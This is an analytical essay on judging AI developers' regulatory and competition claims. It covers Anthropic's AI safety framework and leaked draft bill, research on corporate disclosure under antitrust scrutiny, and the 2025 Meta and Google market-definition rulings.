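Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to a large developer's cost per customer job and $3 to a small developer's. Some small developers raise their prices and others close, so the market price rises by $2. The large developer now earns $1 more per job, so it profits from the rule unless it loses a lot of sales at the higher price. A regulator who saw only the extra $1 in costs would take the large developer's support for the rule as a sacrifice.

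Pennington, the 1965 case in the Noerr-Pennington doctrine's name, involved an accusation of this kind. A small coal company alleged that large mines had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large mines would pay those wages too, but they used more machinery and fewer workers, so the small mines would suffer most.

The first of the four questions must therefore be about *net* cost, which is the developer's own cost minus whatever it gains from its rivals' losses. If the net cost is negative, even a developer with no interest in safety would support the rule, so supporting it is not evidence of concern for safety.

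But critics of AI developers often overlook that a developer gains from a rule only if it burdens companies that take its business or soon might. Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI and Google, which can afford to comply with almost any rule. Driving out a startup that sells to a few hospitals would do little for Anthropic. It would gain much more from a rule that burdened *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because customers can switch to them cheaply. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of seeking such a rule. In July 2026 Anthropic didn't sign an industry letter defending open-weight models, even after OpenAI and Google had reconsidered and signed.

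### Is Anthropic seeking regulatory capture?

David Sacks has made the best-known version of this accusation. He argues that Amodei uses fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. This would be regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it regulates. He also says that a new agency would create long queues for approval and handicap the US against China. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise argues that stricter rules would probably entrench Anthropic. Sacks also has an interest in the outcome, because he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists invest in the sort of startups he wants to protect.

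In September 2026 Sacks went further. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and wanted product liability to discipline them instead of an approval regime. In effect, he was demanding a costly signal. If Amodei believes what he says, he should slow down first. This would be a fair test if slowing down alone made the world safer, but Anthropic says it would make the world less safe. If Anthropic is right, its refusal doesn't show whether it is sincere, because a sincere company would refuse too.

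Amodei had replied to the charge of regulatory capture in an August post on X, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He cited two California bills, SB 53 and SB 1047, which he said completely exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. This overstates how much SB 53 exempts. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but a smaller company that trains a very large model still has duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

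He also wrote that Anthropic's preferred way of pacing would restrain the very best models but not the companies that are catching up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". A month later, he wrote that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage. Both could be true if the leaders kept their places relative to each other while the followers gained on all of them. But a regulator shouldn't credit Anthropic with a sacrifice that its chief executive elsewhere says is unnecessary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for everyone to slow down. A limit that froze every developer in place would protect Anthropic's lead, while a limit on the leaders alone would shrink it, so the wording of the rule matters more than the motive behind it.

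Two texts make it possible to check. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a list of what it wanted governments to require. In October a draft bill leaked, dated September 29. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that Anthropic's name doesn't appear anywhere in its 37 pages. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirming that it translates the framework into legislative language. The two differ in ways that matter:

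| Provision | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations *and* either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, with a second tier for those above $500 million in revenue |
| Evaluators | Must be independent; government could license them, rate them and assign them at random | Certify themselves, with no license |
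| Blocking a dangerous model | Several options, including action by an agency | A federal court decides, and can suspend a model for 45 days at first |
| State safety laws | Give way only to a federal law as strong as the framework's toughest measures | Give way on disclosure, incident reports and evaluations |

The framework's coverage supports Amodei. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta as above the framework's thresholds. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, so the company had moved toward exempting more small firms.

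The draft gives Sacks a better case, because its basic definition drops the revenue and spending tests. Performing 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour, if each does 400 trillion useful operations a second. Many startups can raise that amount, though it excludes staff, data and failed attempts. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, which is roughly what the framework had proposed. How much the wider definition would hurt startups depends on which duties fall on the lower tier. A duty to report disasters costs a company little unless one happens, but paying for an outside evaluation every 180 days could be a serious expense for a company with 30 employees.

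But Sacks overstates how far the threshold is from the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his claim that the leading models use about 100 times as much compute. Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations, at most ten times the threshold. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Even so, a startup just above the threshold may be building a model closer to the frontier than Sacks suggests.

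Safety advocates have the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft protects Anthropic from the government. Evaluators could compete to be the least bothersome, and the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer but would not be told to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. This criticism and the claim that the bill burdens small rivals can both be right only if its paperwork is expensive for startups and its enforcement is too weak to trouble a large developer.

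Hashim's criticism has the better support in the present texts. The draft's provisions on evaluators, blocking powers and state laws are easier on Anthropic than the framework's were, and the company circulated the draft privately to congressional offices. The case that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors rests mainly on one definition in an unfinished draft, and on whether the final rules include duties that open-weight developers can't meet, such as being able to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic could easily comply with that duty because it controls access to its models, but an open-weight developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

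After the criticism, Cimino promised to narrow the language on state laws, and Amodei wrote in November that federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them shouldn't shield a company from liability. So far these are only statements. A revised bill that restored the revenue and spending tests and gave the government real power over evaluators would be much better evidence, because Anthropic would have to comply with it if it passed.

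## How companies' disclosures change under antitrust scrutiny

AI developers have dealt with antitrust authorities for only a few years, so there is little evidence of how scrutiny affects what they disclose, but there is much more about other companies. Economists have compared what companies reported while under investigation with what they reported at other times, and have looked for sudden changes at the thresholds where a deal comes to officials' attention. They have mostly found companies choosing what to report and how to present it, and much less outright lying.

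### Reported profits

A company's profit for a year differs from the cash it took in, because accountants try to record income and costs in the year they belong to. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts toward December's profit. Adjustments like this are called *accruals*. Some leave managers little choice, but others depend on their judgment, for instance about how many customers will never pay or how fast a machine will wear out.

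*Discretionary accruals* are the part of a company's accruals that managers may have chosen. Researchers use data on other companies in the same industry to predict a company's normal accruals from its sales growth and the value of its buildings and equipment, and they treat any difference from that prediction as discretionary. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has predicted accruals of −$40 million, mostly because equipment loses value, and actual accruals of −$55 million. Its discretionary accruals are then −$15 million, or −1.5% of its assets, and its profit is $15 million lower than the researchers would expect.

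A company suspected of monopoly has a reason to report lower profits, because US authorities have argued in such cases that very high accounting profits are a sign of monopoly power. Cahan (1992), in *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals*, studied 15 years of accounts from 48 American firms that had been investigated for monopoly. Their discretionary accruals were lower during the investigations than in other years, while those of a matched group of uninvestigated firms stayed the same.

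Companies whose mergers are under investigation seem to do something similar, using accruals to lower their reported profits during economic expansions but not during recessions (Makar and Alam, 1998, *Earnings Management and Antitrust Investigations*). This fits the motive, since a company has less need to look poor when a recession has already cut its profits. Outside the United States, *Does European Union Policy Making Explain Accounting Choices?* (Koenigsgruber and Windisch, 2014) found that companies under investigation by the European Commission's competition department also used accruals to reduce their reported income.

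For most companies the effect is probably small. In a follow-up study, *The Valuation Of Discretionary Accruals And Antitrust Merger Investigations*, Makar and Alam examined 123 mining and manufacturing companies whose mergers US authorities had investigated between 1973 and 1992. In the year after the initial outcome, the 71 companies that settled had average discretionary accruals of −1.5% of assets. But the median was only −0.2%, and nearly half had positive accruals, which raise reported profits. A few companies with large reductions account for most of the average. An investigation alone is not enough reason to assume that a company has noticeably understated its profits.

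Even a deliberate reduction in reported profits may not be misleading. More than 83% of the companies that settled had agreed to sell assets, so their managers had good reason to expect worse results. Makar and Alam found that investigated companies' discretionary accruals helped predict their later profits, which suggests that managers were using the accruals partly to pass on real information.

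Models of discretionary accruals are also unreliable for firms whose past performance was extreme, as Kothari, Leone and Wasley point out. Suspected monopolists have often been unusually profitable, so some of what looks like manipulation may be error in the model's prediction. Cahan reduced this problem by comparing investigated firms with their own results in other years, but some of it remains because authorities may tend to open cases after exceptionally good years.

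An AI developer that is still losing money has no monopoly profits to hide, but it has to make similar accounting judgments, such as how long its chips will last. If it assumes four years instead of six, it will report larger losses now, and both assumptions may be defensible.

### Deals that companies don't announce

American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a large merger, but not before most small ones. Congress raised the cutoff to $50 million in 2001, and it has since grown with the economy. Officials have to search press reports and securities filings to find out about smaller deals. Managers often want to announce a profitable deal because the news raises the share price, but the announcement may also alert the authorities.

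Barrios and Wollmann (2022), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, tested whether managers act on that risk. The title refers to the mid-twentieth century, when rivals merged quietly so that the government would find out too late to separate them. Securities law requires a listed company that buys another business to report the purchase within four business days if it is worth at least 10% of the buyer's assets. Deals worth 9.9% and 10.1% should otherwise be much alike, so if deals change suddenly at 10%, the rule is the likely cause. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity*.

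The researchers applied it to 7,286 deals from 2002 to 2016 that were too small to require notifying the antitrust authorities. At the 10% line, the share of deals with a report rose from 37% to 71%, and the share between companies in the same industry fell from 42% to 31%. Companies apparently avoided buying rivals when they would have had to tell investors about the deal.

A second comparison, with larger deals, supports this explanation. The authorities already know about these deals, so reporting them to investors adds no antitrust risk. The share reported to investors also jumped at 10%, but the share that were between companies in the same industry didn't fall.

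The size of the effect is less certain. Dividing the 11-point fall by the 34-point jump in reporting suggests that having to report a deal made it about 32 percentage points less likely to be between companies in the same industry. Barrios and Wollmann warn that such estimates are somewhat too high, because their data don't perfectly record which deals were reported.

Those figures mainly cover deals that companies abandoned. To estimate how many deals companies completed without announcing, the researchers started with the total cash that listed companies spend on acquisitions each year, which they must publish even if they never mention the individual deals. The researchers subtracted from those totals the cash value of all the deals in a large commercial database. This left $2.3 trillion in undisclosed mergers between 2002 and 2016, about 30% of all mergers by value and nearly 80% by number.

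The total includes every deal missing from the database, and many of those were probably too small to interest investors. It would also be too high if the database missed deals that companies announced. Barrios and Wollmann didn't measure whether the undisclosed deals harmed competition. A company that didn't disclose a small acquisition usually broke no rule, so the total shows how much a company can lawfully leave out.

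Some companies also seem to adjust the price of a deal to avoid notifying the authorities. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) examined US deals from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification threshold. The cluster moved each year as the threshold rose. It didn't appear among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt.

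A buyer can lower the official price by promising further payments that depend on how the business performs, since it has some freedom in valuing that promise. Kepler and colleagues found more of these arrangements in deals just below the threshold. Buyers in those deals were also more likely to keep the target's chief executive, which may help explain why the seller's managers accepted less. When the two companies were direct competitors, average gross margins in their industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more after deals just below the threshold than after deals just above it.

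The evidence that consumers paid more is thinner, because it comes from comparing one stealth acquisition with two other deals. An excess of deals below a threshold also can't show which ones companies priced to stay under it. Kepler and colleagues mention a study of kidney dialysis companies that found no such excess, which its author attributed to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification. Barrios and Wollmann found no cluster below their 10% threshold either. Sellers dislike accepting less money, so companies may price a deal below a threshold to escape an antitrust review but not just to avoid a report to investors.

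The buyer of an AI startup may be able to avoid notifying the antitrust authorities without adjusting the price. The notification rules depend partly on the book value of the target's assets, and accounting standards exclude most of the software and know-how that a company develops itself. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, conclude that hundreds of acquisitions a year go unreported for this reason, mostly in pharmaceuticals and technology. When Barrios and Wollmann wrote, a company with very few assets on its books, which might well describe a startup with a dozen good researchers and an unreleased model, could typically sell for up to $376 million before anyone had to notify the authorities.

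In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, ordered Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft to list a decade of acquisitions. According to Barrios and Wollmann, the companies disclosed more than 1,000 mergers that they hadn't previously reported. All five companies now develop AI. If one of them claims that it built its position without buying potential rivals, public merger records aren't enough to check the claim.

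### IBM's published inventions

Scrutiny can also make a company publish more. In 1956 IBM settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents to anyone who applied. Two years later it started a bulletin for inventions it chose to publish rather than patent. Once an invention was in print, no rival could patent it and stop IBM from using it.

In *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012) counted 119 inventions that IBM published in 1958 instead of patenting. The number peaked at 4,229 in 1990, by which time IBM patented only one in five of the inventions its researchers reported. They argue that a large collection of patents made an antitrust case more likely, so IBM gave up exclusive rights to reduce the risk. The government sued again in 1969, and the number of published inventions broke from its earlier trend in 1970. After adjusting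 for IBM's size and research spending, they found that the share of inventions it published instead of patenting rose by 19.3% once the case began.

But that share had already risen from 24% in 1958 to 72% in 1967, before the new case. The 1956 settlement could explain the earlier rise, and so could IBM's reward system for researchers. They earned three points toward career milestones for a patent and one for a published invention, but publishing took much less time. These causes are hard to separate with only one company to study.

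A later version of the study, *Defensive Disclosure of Patentable Inventions under Antitrust Enforcement* (2014), adds Xerox and AT&T. Xerox settled an antitrust case in 1975, began publishing inventions in the same way the next year, and then patented less in the fields the settlement affected. AT&T also patented less than other firms in its industry when enforcement was stricter. These two cases make it less likely that the pattern at IBM was a coincidence, although all three companies were exceptionally large.

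An AI developer might similarly publish research, or release a model for anyone to download, partly to look less like a monopolist. An official shouldn't take such openness as proof that the developer faces strong competition.

### Words that employees learn to avoid

In August 2020, The Markup published training documents in which Google told new employees to avoid words such as "crush", "kill" and "block" when writing about competitors. Google also advised them to "assume every document will become public". That October, the Justice Department and 11 states sued Google for monopolizing internet search. In their complaint, they cited the instructions as a lesson Google had learned from the government's earlier case against Microsoft.

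More details of the training became public when the trial opened in September 2023. Bloomberg Tax's *Googlers Followed Common Practice in Avoiding Antitrust Triggers* (2023) describes a 2011 presentation for the search team that discouraged the phrases "market share", "scale" and "dominance", along with metaphors about war, sports, and winning or losing. Employees were also told that Google didn't "leverage" anything or "bundle" products. As early as 2003, Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, wrote that staff should be careful what they said "in both public and private".

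The government's lawyers presented the training as a sign that Google had something to hide. Google had told The Markup that the training was standard, and lawyers who had worked for other large companies agreed. Ted Banks, who had given similar instructions at Kraft, told Bloomberg Tax that careless wording can create a problem where none exists. An advertising manager who writes about Google's share of a "market" may not mean what an antitrust lawyer means by the word, and an employee who boasts about crushing a rival may only mean that Google has a better product.

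Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, replied that training should teach people to obey antitrust law rather than to avoid talking about it. Eleanor Fox, a law professor at New York University, said a practice could be improper even if everyone followed it.

The lawyers are probably right that the training itself is weak evidence of monopoly. If most large companies offer it, a monopolist and a company with strong rivals are about equally likely to do so. The court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, but it had a great deal of other evidence.

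The training mainly affects how an official should read a company's other documents. Once staff have learned not to write "market share", an official can infer almost nothing about the size of that share from the term's absence in their emails. Nobody can correct for this precisely, because the presentation shows what Google taught but not how many people followed the advice. Figures are harder to disguise, so a spreadsheet of customers won and lost is useful whatever its author calls the market.

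Destroying records is more serious than choosing words carefully, because officials can allow for cautious language but can't read deleted messages. Bloomberg Tax also reports that, in a separate case in March 2023, a federal judge upheld accusations that Google had systematically destroyed internal chats.

### Messages to rivals

Companies sometimes have reason to disclose more to the public because their competitors are listening. In 2008 Edward Shoen, chief executive of the truck rental company U-Haul, told investors on a conference call that his main rival, Budget, hadn't matched U-Haul's price increase. He called this "unfortunate for the entire industry" and said U-Haul would wait a while longer before cutting its prices again. U-Haul and its parent company settled FTC charges of attempted collusion 18 months later, according to *Is the Cost of Transparency in Financial Markets Corporate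 Collusion?* by Bourveau, She and Žaldokas.

Their full study, *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* (2019), looks for the same behavior across listed US companies from 1994 to 2012. During those years, many countries adopted leniency laws, which promise amnesty to a cartel member that gives evidence against the others. These laws made secret agreements riskier, particularly for American industries that traded heavily with those countries. If some companies responded by coordinating in public, they should have started disclosing more of what rivals would want to know.

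Companies must file their important customer contracts, but can ask to black out sensitive details such as prices. The researchers found that after the new laws, companies more exposed to them blacked out less. In the industry most exposed to each law, the law accounted on average for 19% of the variation over time in how much a company concealed, and 5% of the variation in its talk about products on calls with analysts. After Canada adopted its law, three American drug companies stopped blacking out their sales contracts.

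Profits fell only slightly at companies that talked more about their products, but substantially at those that didn't. Bourveau and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra disclosure helped companies keep prices up. Disclosure also increased more in concentrated industries and in those with similar products, where collusion is easier. But the researchers inferred the collusion rather than observing it. Companies with stronger products might have talked about them more and kept their profits without colluding. However, the researchers cite other studies in which companies facing new competition disclosed less, so competition alone doesn't easily explain the increase.

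### Screening public statements for collusion

No official could read every company's calls with analysts to look for remarks like Shoen's. *Public Communication and Collusion* (Duso, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search them by computer for three sorts of remark: a company announcing how it will react to its rivals, saying what they should do, or predicting what they will do. The Canadian retailer Dollarama made the first sort when it described itself as "a price follower, not a price leader".

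The method works as follows:

1. List words about strategy, such as "price", "margin" and "capacity", and words about competition, such as "competitor", "industry" and "peer".
2. Combine each with words that express an intention ("should", "will"), an action ("raise", "cut") or a state of the market ("oversupply", "discipline"). This produces pairs such as "price increase" and "industry should".
3. Edit the pairs by hand. The researchers added some, such as "whole industry", and dropped others, such as "reduce price", which usually suggests healthy competition. They ended up with 108 pairs about strategy and 503 about competition.
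4. Count the pairs from each list in every call.
5. Use a commercial database to identify each company's competitors.
6. Flag companies that score high repeatedly and whose competitors also score high in the same quarter. The authority decides what counts as high, for example the top 1% of calls.
7. Have officials read the flagged calls in full.

The researchers applied this to about 367,000 calls by nearly 15,000 companies between 2004 and 2022. Roughly a fifth of the calls contained pairs from both lists. The companies they picked for closer reading included two lock makers, Assa Abloy and Allegion. One day in April 2018, Assa Abloy told analysts that it expected to raise prices further and that competitors were announcing increases too. Later that day, an analyst asked Allegion about those comments, and an executive called Allegion "a price leader". The following month, Allegion announced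 an increase and said its competitors "should move" as well. Duso and colleagues stress that they accuse neither company of collusion.

The paper doesn't measure how often the method is wrong. It notes that the method can flag innocent companies and miss guilty ones, and that a stricter cutoff reduces the first error but increases the second. Measuring these error rates would require one set of companies known to have colluded and another known not to have. The paper cautions that when other research used a similar method to measure business risk, about half the variation between companies and quarters was measurement error. The method also can't distinguish "we will reduce capacity" from "we will not reduce capacity".

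An invented example shows why the missing error rates matter. Suppose 10 of 10,000 groups of competitors are colluding, and the method flags 80% of guilty groups and 1% of innocent ones. It would flag 8 guilty groups and about 100 innocent ones, so only about 7% of the flagged groups would be colluding. That could still be a good use of officials' time, since reading 108 sets of calls is much easier than reading 10,000, but a flag would be very weak evidence against any one company.

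An early version of the method helped the European Commission decide to inspect tire manufacturers in 2024. Duso and colleagues report that the EU's General Court held in July 2025 that the screening had provided sufficient grounds for the inspections, which require much less evidence than proving a cartel. Geza Sapi, one of the researchers, works in the Commission's cartel department and was involved in the tire case, so he has some interest in the method's reputation.

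Authorities would need to adapt the method before using it on AI developers. The word pairs are mostly about prices and capacity, but AI developers could also coordinate on when to release models or how fast to train them. The step that identifies competitors also works poorly for very large companies. The database lists 438 competitors for Microsoft, including Logitech, which makes computer mice. Executives who have had training like Google's may also avoid the words on the list. European companies used the suspicious pairs more often than North American ones, and the researchers suggest that American firms may simply be more careful about their language.

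Statements about safety are harder to classify. Duso and colleagues argue that a company has no legitimate competitive reason to tell its rivals to raise prices. Dario Amodei's essays similarly tell the whole industry how fast it should develop AI, but the reason he gives has nothing to do with profit. Chatbot subscribers alleged in a September 2026 lawsuit that such calls by the leading developers amounted to an illegal agreement. A program that counts words can't distinguish a sincere safety proposal from an invitation to collude, and the same statement could be both.

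### What to expect from AI developers

When an AI developer under investigation makes a specific factual claim, an official can reasonably start by assuming that the claim is true, but that the developer chose it because it helps its case. She should expect the most important omissions to be things that no rule requires the developer to disclose.

This assumption could be too generous, because researchers can count deals, accruals and word pairs but not undiscovered lies, so their methods are bound to find more slant than falsehood. Companies under review sometimes give false information, as Facebook did about matching WhatsApp accounts. Journals may also be less likely to publish a study that finds no change in disclosure, which would make slant look more common than it is.

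Few of these studies measure what companies say about their competition, and a company that understates its profits won't necessarily misdescribe its rivals. The closest example in AI is Microsoft, which listed OpenAI as a competitor while authorities were looking into their partnership, but OpenAI was also competing more with Microsoft at the time.

The companies under investigation in these studies generally wanted to look less profitable or less dominant. An AI developer that is raising money may slant its statements the other way.

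If a developer tells a competition authority that it has five serious rivals, officials can be fairly confident that all five exist and sell something similar. They should be much less sure that the developer's customers ever consider those rivals, or that the developer would have named the same five before the inquiry began. A sales plan from the year before the inquiry would show which companies the developer was worried about.

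## Testing claims about market structure

A developer that claims to face fierce competition is claiming that if it raised its price or let its product get worse, it would lose so many customers that it would regret the change. To test this, officials need more than a list of rivals. They have to find out how many customers would leave and which products they would switch to. In 2025 two American judges ruled on claims of this kind, one with measurements of switching and one who had to rely much more on predictions.

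### Which products belong in a market

Economists define a market with the *hypothetical-monopolist test*. They take a small group of products and imagine that one company sells all of them. If that company could make more money through a small, lasting price increase, usually to about 5% above the competitive level, the group is a market. If too many customers would leave, economists add the next closest product and try again.

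Suppose an AI assistant called A has 1,000 subscribers. (These figures are invented.) Each pays $20 a month and costs $8 to serve, so A earns $12,000 a month. If A raised its price to $21, it would lose 100 subscribers and earn $13 from each of the other 900, or $11,700. A would earn less by raising its price, so it isn't a market by itself.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 would move to assistant B, 10 would move to assistant C, and 30 would give up paid assistants. The *diversion ratio* from A to B, meaning the share of A's lost customers who go to B, is 60%. A company that owned both assistants would keep those 60 people. If B also earns $12 from each subscriber, they add $720, which brings the owner's total to $12,420, or $420 more than before. A and B together are therefore a market, and C is outside it even though a few customers go there. If only 20 people had moved to B, the owner's total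 would have been $11,940, and the market would have to be wider.

The number of customers who leave matters as much as where they go. If an extra dollar drove away only 50 of A's subscribers, A would earn $12,350 and could profitably raise its price without owning anything else, even if all 50 went to B. A company can therefore face little competition even when it names a real rival and proves that its departing customers go there.

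Many assistants and most social media apps have free versions, so officials ask instead whether the company could profitably make the product about 5% worse. For example, a social network might show more advertisements, or an AI developer might set tighter limits on use.

### Meta's claim about TikTok and YouTube

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020 for monopolizing "personal social networking". It argued that Meta's Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. Meta had an interest in this answer, because a wider market would make its share smaller. Judge James Boasberg nevertheless ruled in its favor in November 2025. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) rests mainly on measurements of what users did.

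Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List tracked how long 6,000 people spent on each app on their phones. After four weeks, he divided them at random into two groups. For the next four weeks, he paid one group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and paid the other a fixed weekly amount. The group with the hourly incentive cut their use by about two-thirds.

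People who gave up time on Facebook moved more of it to YouTube than to any other app, followed by Instagram and TikTok. But a popular app will gain time whenever people have more time to spend, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of the same people's time before the experiment. A ratio above 1 means that people turned to the app more than their usual habits would predict. When people gave up time on Facebook, the ratios were 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. When they gave up time on Instagram, the ratios were 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. By this measure, Snapchat, which the FTC included in the market, was a slightly weaker substitute than TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC left out.

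Facebook's closest substitute by this measure was Instagram, which Meta also owns, so Meta, like the owner of A and B in the example, keeps some of the time people stop spending on Facebook. List's experiment also can't show how many people would leave if the apps got 5% worse, because $4 an hour is a large incentive to stop using a free app.

The court also had four natural experiments, meaning outside events that revealed how users react:

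| Event | How long it lasted | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of Meta's apps, October 2021 | Several hours | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| India's ban on TikTok, from 2020 | Nine months of data | Time on Facebook rose by over 60% and on Instagram by 150% |
| TikTok's US shutdown, January 2025 | About half a day | Time on Instagram rose by 58% or 72%, and on Facebook by 10% or 12%, depending on the measure |
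| YouTube outage, 2018 | 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose by 7% |

For India, List combined data from several other countries into a weighted average that had matched Indian usage before the ban. In that average, time on Facebook didn't change and time on Instagram rose by only about 25%, so the ban probably caused most of the increase in India.

Boasberg conceded that none of these events was the 5% test. An outage removes a product, so it drives out even people who would not leave over a few more advertisements. The Indian ban lasted long enough to show more than a brief reaction, but it happened in a different country. He still thought the results were consistent and too large to ignore. He also gave weight to Meta's spending, which included about $4 billion in 2024 on Reels, the short videos it had introduced to compete with TikTok. Meta would probably not have spent so much if it were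 only pretending to fear TikTok.

### Who produced the evidence, and what the FTC said against it

Almost all the evidence about switching came from Meta's side. It included List's work, a panel of nearly 50,000 users whose phones Meta tracked, and Meta's internal files. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own experts, so Meta presumably bore the cost of the experiment. The main exception was YouTube's own analysis of the 2025 TikTok shutdown. YouTube looked at people who tried to open TikTok, found it down and opened another app within five minutes. They spent the most time on Facebook, then on Instagram, then in the Chrome web browser, and then on YouTube itself. (The court disregarded Chrome because a browser can lead to almost anything.)

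Meta's interest in the case could have affected which studies it brought to court, but it couldn't easily have affected how 6,000 randomly assigned people spent their time. It also couldn't easily have affected a Meta executive's remark, written after the 2018 outage and two years before the lawsuit, that YouTube "cannibalizes us already". The FTC had a strong incentive to find a flaw in this evidence or produce its own measurements, but Boasberg found that the agency offered no empirical evidence of switching.

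The FTC had an argument against trusting Meta's figures, based on the *Cellophane fallacy*. In 1956 the Supreme Court decided that du Pont, which made cellophane, competed with the makers of other wrapping materials because customers switched between them. Critics replied that du Pont might already have raised its price so far that customers had started switching. A monopolist can therefore appear to have close rivals at its current price even if it would have none at a competitive price.

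Boasberg answered that the FTC's main complaint about price was that Meta showed too many advertisements, and that these barely affected usage. People who saw no advertisements used Facebook only 7% more, while Meta estimated that people who downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17% to 26% less. This is a good answer if advertisements were the main way Meta overcharged its users. He also argued that the fallacy is a danger only if Meta is a monopolist, which the FTC hadn't shown. That is close to circular, since the purpose of defining the market was to find out whether Meta was a monopolist.

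The FTC also argued that Meta had merely entered a second market. If the only supermarket in town starts selling pet food, it competes with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries. On this view, TikTok competes with Facebook's videos but not with its posts from friends. But people had started moving from Meta's apps to TikTok before Meta launched Reels, which counts against this argument. And when Meta gave Reels to some Instagram users but not others, those who had it spent less time on the feed that shows friends' posts. By 2025, content from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram.

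The FTC's main economic expert, Scott Hemphill, had interests too. Before the FTC hired him, he had urged it to bring the case and advised it on whom to question. Boasberg doubted that Hemphill had weighed the evidence objectively but still considered each argument on its merits.

With TikTok and YouTube included in the market, Meta had about 30% of the time Americans spent on these apps. Without YouTube, its share was 54% by Hemphill's own measure, or 62% counting daily users instead of time. Courts rarely find a monopoly below about 65%, so Meta would have won either way. But the ruling supports Meta's claim only as a description of the market in 2025. Boasberg accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, or even when the FTC sued in 2020. An official therefore shouldn't use the ruling to defend what Meta said about its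 competition ten years earlier.

The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. Its spokesperson said that Meta's market power was on display "for everyone to see in 2020" (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). Lawyers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn (Koenig, *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*, 2026). In October 2026, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

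### Google and the prediction about AI

Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in its search case in August 2024, partly because the company had paid others, such as Apple, to make it the default search engine. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, issued on September 2, notes that no witness at the first trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the remedies hearing, which began in April 2025, described it as such a threat.

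ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time of the first trial, so people may have learned more since. But the two sides' interests had also changed. The government had won its case about search and now wanted the remedies to cover AI products, so that Google couldn't dominate those too. Google wanted mild remedies and could argue that AI was already bringing the competition the government wanted. Since both sides now benefited from treating AI as important, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

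Mehta could check some facts about AI use. OpenAI had estimated its share of the US AI chatbot market in December 2024 at about 85%, with Google's Gemini at 7% and Anthropic's Claude at 3%. Google had estimated daily queries in March 2025 at 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, over 200 million for Meta AI and 140 million for Gemini, with fewer for Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity. On Google's figures, ChatGPT handled about 71% of the queries to those six products.

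Mehta nevertheless called the field "highly competitive". He relied largely on testimony from executives of Google, which wanted to avoid tough remedies, and OpenAI, which had reason not to look dominant with its 85% share. If chatbots were a market of their own, that share would be well above the level at which courts start to suspect a monopoly.

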